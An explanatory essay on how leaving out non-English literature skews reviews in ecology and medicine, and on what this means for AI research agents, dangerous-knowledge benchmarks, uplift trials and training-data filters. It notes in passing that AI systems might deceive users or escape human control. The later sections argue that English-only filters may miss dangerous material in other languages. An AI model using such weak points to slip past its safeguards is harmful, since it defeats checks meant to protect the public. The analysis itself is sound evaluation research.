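In ecology, studies in different languages often cover different species and places, so leaving some out can change the result even if nobody holds back negative findings. Konno, Akasaka and colleagues (2020), in *Ignoring non‐English‐language studies may bias ecological meta‐analyses*, examined 40 articles that contained ecological meta-analyses and had at least one author at a Japanese institution. Most of these teams could presumably read Japanese, yet 36 of the articles included only English studies. Three had searched in both languages and contained four meta-analyses with enough data to compare the two.

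One of the four was about what happens to biodiversity when farmers abandon rice fields. On average, the 11 estimates from English-language studies showed a gain and the 47 from Japanese-language studies showed a loss. The average of all 58 was a loss, so someone who read only the English-language studies would have got the direction wrong.

All the studies took place in Japan, but nearly all the estimates for plants, amphibians, fish and complex landscapes came from Japanese-language papers. After Konno and colleagues controlled for the type of species and landscape, the results no longer differed significantly between languages. The English-language studies may have been right about the species they covered, but their results were a poor guide to other species.

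The other three meta-analyses had less dramatic results. In one, on how light affects leaf lifespan, the average effect in English-language studies was 23 per cent stronger than in Japanese-language ones and 7 per cent stronger than in all studies together. That difference remained after the researchers allowed for plant family, country and measurement method. The other two, on forest thinning, showed no significant difference in the main comparison. In one of them, the Japanese-language studies had larger effects within the subset of studies that reported enough statistics.

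Four comparisons are too few to show how often ecological conclusions would change. Konno and colleagues needed at least ten estimates in each language, which favours subjects with a large Japanese literature. They also had to treat several estimates from one study as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. For example, the 34 Japanese estimates on leaves came from just two studies.

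### Places and species without English evidence

A conservationist may care less about a measure's average effect than about whether anyone has tried it on a particular species. In *Tapping into non-English-language science for the conservation of global biodiversity*, Amano, Berdejo-Espinola and colleagues (2021) measured how much of this evidence is missing from the English-language literature. They recruited 38 native speakers of 16 languages, who checked the title and abstract of every paper in 326 journals, 419,679 in all. They found 1,234 studies that tested a conservation measure, about one in every 340 papers. The English database they used for comparison had 4,412 studies that met the same criteria.

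The team divided the world map into squares of two degrees, which are about 220 kilometres wide at the equator. English studies covered 952 squares, and studies in other languages added 238, an increase of 25 per cent. The increases for particular groups of animals were:

| Group | Increase in squares covered | Species added | Increase in species covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibians | 12% | 9 | 5% |
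| Birds | 16% | 217 | 32% |
| Mammals | 12% | 64 | 9% |

Including non-English studies increased coverage of threatened species by 23 per cent for birds and 3 per cent for mammals, but not at all for amphibians. A Spanish-language study tested whether guard dogs reduce conflict between farmers in Patagonia and predators such as the endangered Andean mountain cat. A Japanese-language study reported that relocating endangered Blakiston's fish owls was effective. According to *Growth of non‐English‐language literature on biodiversity conservation*, most information on Japan's endemic and threatened bats is available only in Japanese.

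Angulo, Diagne and colleagues (2021), in *Non-English languages enrich scientific knowledge*, made a similar comparison for the economic costs of invasive species. They searched in 15 languages and compared the results with InvaCost, a database that then contained only English sources. The comparable part of their data had 2,500 cost entries, slightly more than the 2,396 in English, and covered 249 species and 15 countries missing from the English data. Including these entries raised the recorded global cost for 1970 to 2017 by $214 billion, or 16.6 per cent, from $1.288 trillion.

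The number of entries exaggerates how much literature was missing. Angulo and colleagues had 5,212 entries before they removed recent and unpublished material, and 3,289 of those came from just 97 documents in Spanish. The non-English entries came from 356 documents in total, compared with 838 for the English entries. The search for non-English sources was also more targeted.

Adding non-English sources raised the total recorded cost of invasive species by 16.6 per cent. The number of entries rose much more, partly because the non-English sources more often covered a single locality and more often recorded what authorities spent on managing the species than the damage the species did. Adding documents can only raise a total, so the increase doesn't mean that English-language authors underestimate costs. The regional breakdown changed much more than the total, with non-English sources supplying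 about 56 per cent of the recorded cost for South America.

### Why most medical reviews barely change

In medicine, several teams have removed the non-English trials from existing meta-analyses and usually found little change. In the largest early study, *How important are comprehensive literature searches and the assessment of trial quality* (2003), Egger, Jüni and colleagues found 159 reviews based on thorough searches without language restrictions. Fifty of these included both English trials (485 in total) and trials in other languages (115). Removing the non-English trials changed the estimated effect by less than 5 per cent in 29 of the 50 reviews. Among the other 21, the treatment looked less beneficial in 16 and more beneficial in 5.

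On average, the non-English trials showed effects 16 per cent more beneficial than the English ones, the opposite of what the German pairs suggested. The trials in those pairs had the same authors and were similar in quality, but the non-English trials here tended to be smaller and of lower quality, and such trials often exaggerate benefits. Egger and Jüni's team therefore advised reviewers with limited resources to prioritise checking trial quality over extensive searches and translation.

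Later studies mostly reached the same conclusion. In 2012, Morrison and colleagues reviewed the studies of language restriction and found no evidence that it biased reviews of conventional medicine, as reported in *Should we search Chinese biomedical databases when performing systematic reviews?* (Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues, 2015). Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues (2020) also found that excluding non-English publications did not change the conclusions of the reviews they examined.

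Since September 2018, IQWiG, the institute that assesses treatments for Germany's health system, has limited its searches to publications with full texts in English or German. *Searching for non-English literature may be unnecessary for German HTA Reports* examines the institute's earlier reports and tentatively supports that policy. It focused on non-drug treatments, for which the researchers expected to find more non-English publications.

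The evidence from orthodontics is less clear. *Language bias in orthodontic systematic reviews* (Mheissen, Spineli and colleagues, 2024) examined 174 reviews and could compare languages in 14 meta-analyses. Non-English studies showed effects 0.29 standard deviations larger on average, but the confidence interval ran from 0.63 larger to 0.05 smaller, so the study can't rule out either no difference or a large one. Non-English studies made up only 3.8 per cent of all the studies in the reviews. Assuming equal weights, a difference of 0.29 would change a pooled effect by about 0.01 standard deviations at that share, and by about 0.12 at a share of 40 per cent.

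Removing the non-English studies from a review can show only the effect of those the reviewers found, and they usually find few. *Grey literature in systematic reviews* covered 129 reviews of treatments relevant to children. All but one had searched for non-English studies, but only 15 included any. *The prevalence of and factors associated with inclusion of non-English language studies* (Rasmussen and Montgomery, 2018) examined 123 social-science reviews from the Campbell Collaboration, an international research network. Only 15 openly excluded other languages, but just 17 included a non-English study. Review teams rarely used search terms in other languages, and the review authors surveyed for the paper most often blamed a lack of money and time.

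Chinese databases are an especially large omission. Cohen and colleagues examined 8,680 reviews from Cochrane, the best-known producer of medical reviews, and found that fewer than 3 per cent had searched any of the five major Chinese databases. Less than 6 per cent of the roughly 2,500 journals in those databases were also in Medline. Jia and colleagues argue that earlier studies therefore measured only a fraction of language bias. Their methodological point is right, but nobody knows whether the missing trials would have changed the results.

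### Two reviews that did search in Chinese

Cohen and colleagues describe two reviews of the same blood test for rheumatoid arthritis. One team searched ten databases without language restrictions and included 151 studies, five of them in Chinese. The other searched Medline and CNKI and included 118 studies, 114 of them in Chinese. Only four studies were in both reviews.

The results were nonetheless almost the same. The first review estimated that the test detects 68 per cent of people with the disease, and the second 65 per cent. Both estimated that it correctly clears 95 per cent of people without it. The comparison isn't perfect because the second team was interested only in Chinese patients and gave few details of the versions of the test used. But missing more than a hundred studies hardly affected the first team's estimate.

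Two reviews of acupuncture for chronic asthma reached different conclusions. One searched only English databases and found 12 trials with 350 patients and no evidence in favour of acupuncture. The other also searched Chinese databases and found 22 trials with 3,058 patients and a significant improvement in breathing tests. But acupuncture trials from China have an unusual record, so the larger review isn't necessarily more accurate.

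### Are the missing studies worse?

Vickers, Harland and colleagues, in *Do certain countries produce only positive results?*, read the Medline abstracts of 252 acupuncture trials published between 1966 and mid-1995. Every trial from China, Japan, Hong Kong and Taiwan favoured acupuncture. Among 405 trials of other treatments, the treatment being tested did better than the alternative in 99 per cent of those published in China, 97 per cent in Russia or the Soviet Union, 95 per cent in Taiwan, 89 per cent in Japan and 75 per cent in England.

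It is hard to believe that 99 per cent of honestly reported trials would succeed. Vickers and colleagues suggest publication bias as a possible explanation, and weak methods or invented data could also contribute. The second asthma review may therefore have added thousands of patients from a literature with almost no reported failures. The additional trials changed the conclusion but may have made it less accurate.

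The pattern may not hold for more recent trials. Fewer than half of the Chinese-language articles that Jia and colleagues traced from registries were positive. Registration probably makes it harder for researchers to hide a failed trial, though the two samples also differ in other ways. Vickers and colleagues sorted trials by country rather than language. A reviewer who excludes papers in Chinese because they distrust Chinese trials would still include Chinese trials published in English.

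Reports of plagiarism and invented data in China have raised similar doubts, but English-language journals have the same problem. Of 788 English-language articles retracted from PubMed between 2000 and 2010, 33 per cent came from the United States and 11 per cent from China, according to a study that Cohen and colleagues cite. These shares don't measure how common fraud is in each country, partly because the United States publishes so many papers.

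Comparisons of the quality of English and non-English studies have mixed results. *Adherence to published standards of reporting* (1998) compared 32 German and 89 English reports of placebo-controlled trials and found no difference in how completely they described their methods. Only half of the reports met 9 or more of the 18 criteria. In conservation, Amano and colleagues found that studies in 10 of the 16 non-English languages had weaker designs than those in English, but this was not true of Spanish or Portuguese. A reviewer who left out Portuguese-language studies to raise the standard of evidence would lose 25 randomised studies.

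Reviewers can check directly for weak methods in trials published in any language, so they can also find weak English trials. In many trials, it is unclear whether doctors could foresee which treatment the next patient would get. Doctors who can foresee this can steer healthier patients towards the new treatment. Egger and Jüni's team found that trials where this was unclear reported larger benefits, and that excluding them often reduced the estimated effect substantially.

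Researchers still disagree about how to treat weak studies. Egger and Jüni's team worried that a wider search could add bias by bringing in poor trials. Amano and colleagues argue that discarding weak studies can delay or misinform decisions where little other evidence exists. Each argument makes sense in its own field. A poor trial adds little when a drug already has thirty good ones, but a poor study may be the only evidence available on relocating a particular owl species.

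### When the missing studies matter

Doctors usually expect a drug to work in much the same way in different countries. If it does, missing trials will change the pooled effect mainly when researchers chose the publication language based on the result, or when the missing trials differ in quality. In the arthritis reviews, a great many studies were missing, but their results were almost the same as those of the included studies, so the estimate barely moved. In ecology, the effect itself varies with the species and the place, and researchers often write about local species in the local language, so leaving out those studies can change the estimate.

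Traditional medicine has a regional literature too. According to *How to conduct systematic reviews more expeditiously?*, Moher and colleagues found that language restrictions did not change reviews of conventional treatments but substantially altered those of complementary medicine. Reviewers seem to expect this, since about half of the Cochrane reviews that searched Chinese databases were on complementary or alternative medicine. Within conventional medicine, Egger and Jüni's team found that non-English trials were more important in psychiatry, rheumatology and orthopaedics than in other specialities.

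The reassuring results for conventional medicine mostly cover trials that English databases already list. For a drug tested mainly in China, the share of missing evidence could be far higher than in the reviews behind those results. Cohen and colleagues say it is largely unknown whether searching Chinese databases would change reviews outside complementary medicine.

### What carries over to AI-written reviews

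If someone asks an AI research assistant whether a widely tested drug works, an answer based only on English trials will probably be close to one based on all the trials it could have found. The evidence for this comes from medical meta-analyses, which give each trial an explicit weight. But an assistant usually describes papers in prose without weighting them, so there is no simple way to calculate how much a missing paper would have changed its answer.

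People also ask assistants many questions that call for an overview instead of an average, such as which measures protect a species or where researchers have tested them. Gaps in coverage are errors in the answers to these questions. The evidence on invasive species suggests that assistants limited to journal articles would miss some relevant material in any language, because managers and public agencies often record the costs of these species in reports.

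Readers can often, but not always, tell what a review written by people left out. Of the 15 Campbell reviews that excluded other languages, seven gave no reason, and another 27 of the 123 didn't state any language criteria. But systematic reviews normally list the databases they searched and count the studies they rejected, so another team can search CNKI and compare the results, as happened with the arthritis test. Asta's reports list the papers they cite, but not the relevant ones that the search missed or a later step discarded.

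An assistant can therefore summarise every paper it cites correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. For example, if it found only the six English studies of abandoned rice fields, it could conclude that abandonment is good for biodiversity.

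## What does the gap mean for AI safety research done with AI?

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, for example by deceiving their users or escaping human control. AI systems now do a growing part of this research, so whatever they miss in the literature could affect its results. The language coverage gap is probably a minor problem for technical papers, because most are in English and AI agents miss most of the English ones too. It probably matters more for laws, standards and political debate.

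### How much of the research does AI do?

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. Soni (2026) reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* that people and AI worked together on more than 90 per cent of the research, and that Claude did not work fully autonomously on any part of it. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

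In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6 per cent of Anthropic's computing power for AI research, and 12 per cent of the computing power for research carried out by AI itself. Both percentages may be too low, because Anthropic counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October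 2026* (2026).

Other companies' figures are no easier to verify. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says the public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk assessors have.

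### What an agent needs the literature for

Much of AI research requires no literature search. Missing a paper in Japanese won't make an agent worse at writing code, running an experiment or looking for errors in a log.

*SAGE* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives two common reasons for searching the literature: to check whether anyone has already explored an idea, and to collect related work. An agent that misses a paper in the first kind of search may repeat an experiment, which wastes computing power but still produces a result. In the second kind, a missing paper can make the conclusion wrong. For example, if the only report that a method for detecting deception in models fails is in Korean, an agent reviewing the method could miss the report and recommend the method.

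Agents also increasingly help decide what to study. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. A good choice depends partly on knowing what others have tried, though the experiment did not measure how much Claude relied on published work.

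### Counting AI research in Chinese

CSET's *Counting AI Research* combined CNKI with five mostly English sources, including Web of Science and arXiv, an open repository of research papers. CSET built this database partly to find out how much AI research English-language sources leave out. After comparing publication trends with and without CNKI, it concluded that China's lead in AI research output is greater than many English-language sources suggest.

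This count doesn't measure the papers' quality. According to *The state of global AI research*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), China led in total output from 2017 to 2022, but the United States led among highly cited articles. That comparison may disadvantage work in Chinese, since databases record fewer of the citations to papers in languages other than English.

CSET and ETO can no longer count Chinese-language papers as well as before. Their database now holds more than 280 million articles from five sources, but CNKI is not one of them. ETO's *Documentation* explains that ETO and many other organisations outside China have lost access to many China-based journals. Two of the database's sources, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, also supply most AI research assistants. Comparing an assistant's citations with the database would reveal little about missing Chinese papers,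 because both probably lack many of the same ones.

ETO's method for finding AI safety papers excludes those with neither a title nor an abstract in English. Its analysts trained versions of Specter, a model that does poorly with non-English text, on arXiv papers that their authors had labelled by subject. To identify AI research, they then ran these models on all other articles since 2010 with an English title or abstract. A second program picks out the safety papers from that research.

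To train the second program, ETO's staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked those about safety, which included robustness, unwanted bias and alignment with human values. When tested on articles that people had labelled, the program found about 80 per cent of the safety papers, and 73 per cent of the papers it selected were about safety.

A safety paper without an English title or abstract never reaches either program. About 32 per cent of the articles in the database have no English title, although some of those have an English abstract. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) uses CSET's figures and warns that they miss research published only in languages other than English.

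ETO estimated that safety made up about 2 per cent of AI research between 2017 and 2022 and was growing much faster than the rest. The share among papers written only in Chinese could be higher or lower, but the number of technical safety papers among them is probably small, since AI researchers mostly write in English.

Some AI research appears mostly in Chinese. CSET found that authors at China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, published more AI research in Chinese-language journals than in mainly English ones between 2010 and 2020. A researcher who studied the ministry's use of AI only from English sources could therefore miss more than half of its papers.

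Forecasters judging how close China is to very capable AI have a similar problem. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* examined papers by Chinese scientists, in Chinese and English, from 2018 to 2022. Most were about routine applications, but a significant number concerned technologies that could lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. CSET concluded that China's claims to be working towards it were genuine. An assistant that found only the English papers would have less evidence for judging those claims.

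### Laws, standards and political debate

Besides papers, researchers who study how to govern AI need laws, technical standards, incident reports and speeches, which governments usually write in their own language. An assistant that searches only a scholarly index will miss most of these documents, even those in English, because such indexes collect papers. A deep research agent can reach them on the open web, but it has to search in the right language or find an English account.

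On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published an essay about the loss of human control over AI. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) collected reactions to the essay in *Trump on superintelligence*. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

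The essay's significance is open to dispute. It does not call for slowing AI development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view instead of a change in policy. Its key term, 智能爆发, is also ambiguous. Some Chinese readers understand it more loosely as an "intelligence burst", while "intelligence explosion" in English usually means that AI improves itself faster and faster. An assistant that had only the translation could therefore read a more specific prediction into the essay than its authors intended.

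An agent that searched only in English could still have learned of the essay quickly, because jacquesthibs described it in an English post five days after it came out. The post also reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea".

Journalists also make some Chinese documents accessible to English readers. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) mentions a safety framework from Beijing that warns of a self-accelerating trend in AI. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks that worry researchers at Anthropic.

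Relying on English accounts of Chinese documents works best when the documents are newsworthy. A warning about human extinction in a party journal attracts English commentary within days, but a draft standard for testing AI agents may attract none. A research agent that relies on these accounts may therefore find what Chinese officials say about catastrophe but little about what they require companies to do.

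Such omissions are also harder to repair than a missing technical paper. An agent that misses a paper testing a safety method can run the test again, but it can't learn by experiment what a Chinese regulation requires or what went wrong at a company in Shenzhen. Thorbecke argues that the United States and China should create direct channels for companies and researchers to share safety information. These would help with incidents that companies are willing to discuss, even if no one has published a report.

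### How much agents miss in English

Agents miss most of the relevant literature even when language is unlikely to be the cause. In *TaxoBench*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) gave seven deep research agents the topic of each of 72 highly cited surveys of research on large language models. The surveys together cite 3,815 papers, and the researchers checked how many of each survey's papers the agents found.

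| Agent | Share of the experts' papers found | Share of the agent's papers that the experts had cited |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.92% | 29.29% |
| Gemini | 15.23% | 18.92% |
| Grok | 12.82% | 29.35% |
| Perplexity | 6.61% | 7.47% |
| DeepSeek | 4.61% | 14.26% |
| Qwen | 4.35% | 7.83% |
| Doubao | 3.15% | 3.83% |

The best agent, o3, found about 11 of the 53 papers in an average survey. In a later test of three current agents, the highest recall was 25.14 per cent, and the gains came mainly from listing more papers, which made the lists less precise. In 119 of the 504 runs, the agent found the survey itself, whose reference list contains all the papers the agent was supposed to find.

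A reference list is a demanding standard because another team of experts would have cited somewhat different papers, so an agent's list could be more useful than its score suggests. But the topics are close to those of technical safety research, and nearly all the papers are presumably in English, so language can't explain much of a loss of 75 to 80 per cent.

SAGE had similar results in other fields. Hu and colleagues wrote 1,200 questions about papers in computer science, natural science, healthcare and the humanities. Half have a single correct paper as the answer. The other half resemble requests for a literature review and have about 13 relevant papers each, two of which are central and count double:

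weighted recall = total weight of the relevant papers found ÷ total weight of all relevant papers

GPT-5 did best on both kinds. It identified the single correct paper 71.7 per cent of the time, but its weighted recall on the review questions was only 26.3 per cent. It scored 35.1 per cent in computer science and 18.8 per cent in the humanities. The models in this test date from 2025, so current ones may well do better.

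Hu and colleagues also tested which search method suits an agent. They had DR Tulu, an open agent from Ai2, search a fixed collection of about 200,000 papers with BM25 or with one of two dense retrievers built from language models. On questions with a single correct paper, and with ten results per search, DR Tulu found that paper 81.2 per cent of the time using BM25, against 63.0 and 49.3 per cent using the dense retrievers. Hu and colleagues attribute BM25's lead to the agent writing its queries as strings of keywords, which suit a method that matches words. On the review questions, the better dense retriever was slightly ahead, with 33.0 per cent to BM25's 30.7.

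A developer could reasonably choose BM25 because of the first result, but this would probably widen the language coverage gap, because English keywords seldom match papers written in Chinese.

### Putting the language gap in proportion

To see how much language could add to these losses, suppose an agent finds 25 per cent of the relevant English documents on a subject and 15 per cent of those in other languages. The second rate is 60 per cent of the first, a ratio towards the lower end of those agents achieved when researchers translated the evidence. The document counts are invented.

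| Subject | Relevant documents in English | In other languages | Found | Found if language made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety method | 95 | 5 | 24.5 | 25 |
| AI regulation in East Asia | 40 | 60 | 19 | 25 |

On the technical subject, the agent misses about 75 documents, and the language gap accounts for half a document of that total. On the regulatory subject, the gap accounts for six missed documents. If the agent could find none of the documents in other languages, the gap would account for about one missed document on the technical subject and 15 on the regulatory subject.

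Papers missed because of language may also be harder to recover by searching more. If an agent had a 25 per cent chance of finding a paper in each search, five independent searches would find it 76 per cent of the time. Real searches overlap, so the improvement would be smaller. But more searches won't help if the index lacks the paper. Running thousands of agents may therefore give a company little protection against missing such papers if the agents all share one index.

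The effect on safety research is inferred, because TaxoBench and SAGE did not compare languages, CSET did not test AI assistants, and the experiments with translated evidence were not about safety. To measure the effect directly, researchers could ask people who read Chinese, Japanese and Korean to list the essential documents on a governance question, then check how many of them an agent finds when asked in English. Language coverage also matters for tests of dangerous capabilities, because the language of the available knowledge can affect the result.

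### Papers in English about other languages

Safety researchers also need studies of how models behave in languages other than English, such as whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in Bengali. If reviewers discourage such studies, AI assistants will have fewer to find, even among papers written in English.

Barkhordar and colleagues found signs of this in their study of peer reviews, which measured bias about the language a paper studies, not the language it is written in. They counted a comment as biased if the reviewer judged a paper by its choice of language rather than its scientific merit. They considered a request for tests in more languages fair if the authors had claimed their method worked across languages, and biased otherwise.

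| Papers about | Reviews | Reviews with a biased comment |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 12,125 | 0.37% |
| One language other than English | 676 | 14.79% |
| Chinese only | 352 | 10.5% |
| Several named languages | 1,913 | 4.2% |

The bias sometimes favoured a paper. Of the reviews of papers on a single non-English language, 71 contained a biased negative comment and 31 contained undeserved praise, such as approval of a paper simply for studying a neglected language. Among 73 negative comments that people had identified, 62 per cent demanded evidence that the work would apply to other languages. Another 16 per cent dismissed its importance, for instance because few people would benefit.

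Papers that introduced datasets or tests drew negative comments of this kind in 2.19 per cent of reviews, compared with 0.66 per cent for papers about new models. A study of whether models refuse harmful requests in Bengali would probably belong to the first group. But the sample did not single out safety papers, so reviewers may treat them differently.

Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the reviews. When Barkhordar and colleagues checked it against 529 passages labelled by experts, it missed biased comments more often than it flagged fair ones, so the true rates could be higher. Most of the public reviews are also of papers that conferences accepted. If biased reviews led to rejections, many of the worst cases would be missing from the data, and some of the rejected studies may never have appeared anywhere an assistant could find them.

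## Does the gap distort tests of dangerous knowledge in AI models?

Language can distort tests of dangerous knowledge in both directions, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. Companies and governments test models for dual-use knowledge, which has legitimate uses but could also help someone cause serious harm. These tests are especially concentrated in English, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI companies founded.

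A test in English can underestimate how dangerous a model is if the model has learned dangerous facts from text in other languages. A trial that compares people with and without a model can overestimate the danger if the people without it could have found the same information in a language they didn't search.

### Question sets

The best-known public question set is WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on making models withhold such knowledge, used a version with 3,668. Academics and consultants wrote the questions in English, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The writers left out truly sensitive information and asked about related topics that someone with dangerous knowledge would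 probably also know.

Li and colleagues consider a low score more informative than a high one. A model that can't answer the questions probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but correct answers don't show that a model can put the facts together.

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a programming model, gives scores for four models that anyone can download.

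| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 76.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 65.9% |
| Code World Model | 78.1% | 64.6% |

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the biology questions, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. A high score may therefore partly reflect skill at taking tests. Developers still use the questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes the chemistry set, but warns that it doesn't test whether a model can apply its knowledge to a task with several steps.

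The Virology Capabilities Test is harder. Its questions, also in English, cover practical laboratory problems, and an answer counts only if it identifies every correct statement in a list. Experts who could use the internet, but not language models or colleagues, scored 22 per cent.

### Uplift trials

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Two trials published in February 2026 measured it for novices and got very different results.

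Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices questions and computer tasks from eight tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some worked with several language models and the internet, others with the internet alone. These are the results for two of the tests:

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only |
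|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |

The paper describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate overall, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, which is closer to three and a half times.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a test in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete five tasks. Four of the 77 who could use models (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, as did five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6 per cent).

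So few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A later analysis combining all the tasks estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4 (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). Both trials used models from 2025, and current ones are much stronger.

Hong and colleagues required participants to know enough English to follow written laboratory instructions. Their internet group could use search engines, databases, online textbooks and videos, with no stated limit on the language of a search. Zhang and Knight's team describe their participants' scientific backgrounds but not the languages they could read. People recruited for a study in English probably searched almost entirely in English.

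### How the comparison group's language changes the result

The basic calculation is a subtraction:

uplift = success rate with a model − success rate with the internet alone

The table shows how language can affect both rates. All the figures are invented, and the people with a model are assumed to benefit from sources in either language.

| Languages of the useful sources | Internet group searches in | Success, internet only | Success with a model | Uplift |
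|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Spanish | English | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| English and Spanish | English and Spanish | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| English only | English | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Spanish only | English | 2% | 24% | 22 points |

If the sources are in both languages and the internet group searches only in English, the model appears to triple the success rate. If the group also searches in Spanish, that uplift falls by half, because the information was already public. But a trial that includes only tasks with English sources would measure an uplift of 10 points and miss the much larger benefit on a task whose only useful source is in Spanish.

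The correct uplift figure depends on who might misuse the model. For people who read only English, it is 20 points. The Frontier Model Forum recommends basing the comparison on the resources, expertise and time a user would otherwise have, and building web-search baselines in the relevant languages. If 30 per cent of the people of concern could search in Spanish, the average uplift on the task with sources in both languages would be 17 points (0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 10).

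One result from Zhang and Knight's trial suggests that finding the right source can matter a lot. In a long virology task, the researchers gave every participant the key paper. Those with models scored 53.4 per cent and those without scored 58.2 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. On each of the other seven tests, the novices with models did better. The researchers suspect that providing the paper removed much of the models' advantage, since participants no longer had to search for it. This is weak evidence because the task had other problems, including that part of the instructions was missing.

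The language gap probably matters less for practical skills. In Hong's trial, both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. If someone can't carry out a procedure by hand, a missing paper in Korean is unlikely to be the main reason.

The better evidence that models can use foreign-language sources comes from the experiments with translated evidence, not from uplift trials. People who read only English can use translation software, but they first have to find the document, which often requires search terms they don't know. A capable agent could therefore give them real uplift, which neither trial was designed to measure.

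Few biology tasks probably depend on a source that is not available in English, since most indexed biology papers are in English. But a single open publication can have military value, as did the Soviet book used to design stealth aircraft.

### Do training-data filters work in every language?

Developers can remove dangerous material from a model's training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text.

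The researchers first used a language model to compile a list of 6,178 technical terms from 15,231 biology papers. The filter flagged every document that contained at least two of these terms. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded all flagged documents, about 8.4 per cent of those in the main training stage. In other versions, a second model read the flagged documents and decided which to remove. Even the filter that needed the most computation added less than 1 per cent to the computation used for training.

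To make guessing harder, the team removed WMDP questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also tested models without showing the options together.

| Test | No filter | Strictest filter |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, harder questions | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| WMDP biology, options not shown together | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| General knowledge and reasoning, average | 56.1% | 55.5% |

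The filtered model did no better than chance without the options to compare, and its performance on other subjects barely fell. When the researchers retrained the models on the removed subjects, filtering also held up far better than methods applied after training.

This is good evidence that filtering works on English text. The main training data came from a collection called DCLM. Its compilers kept only documents that software identified as English, according to *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes copying that step for another model. The experiment therefore could not show how well the filter would work on a multilingual collection.

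A filter based on a list of English terms would probably catch less in other languages, although English abstracts and scientific names would still produce some matches. Developers could translate the list, but someone would have to check the filter separately in each language.

Suppose a training collection contains 1,000 dangerous documents, 900 in English and 100 in other languages. O'Brien and colleagues' list caught 98 per cent of the relevant documents in their test set. If it caught 98 per cent of the English documents in this collection but only 30 per cent of the others (an invented figure), 18 English documents and 70 in other languages would remain. Filtering would have removed 91 per cent of the dangerous documents, but about four-fifths of those left would be in other languages.

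A model might still learn little from those 70 documents if each fact appears in only one or two of them. No published comparison appears to settle this for dangerous subjects.

Filters for toxic text already differ between languages. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes the training data of Apertus, an open multilingual model from Switzerland. Its developers built separate programs to remove toxic text in nine languages and left text in less widely used languages unfiltered. Toxic comments are a different problem from dangerous science, but a developer trying to filter out dangerous science would face the same shortage of labelled examples in those languages.

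### What Moonshot disclosed

Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed cyberattack-related material from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model before releasing the model for download. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
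| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

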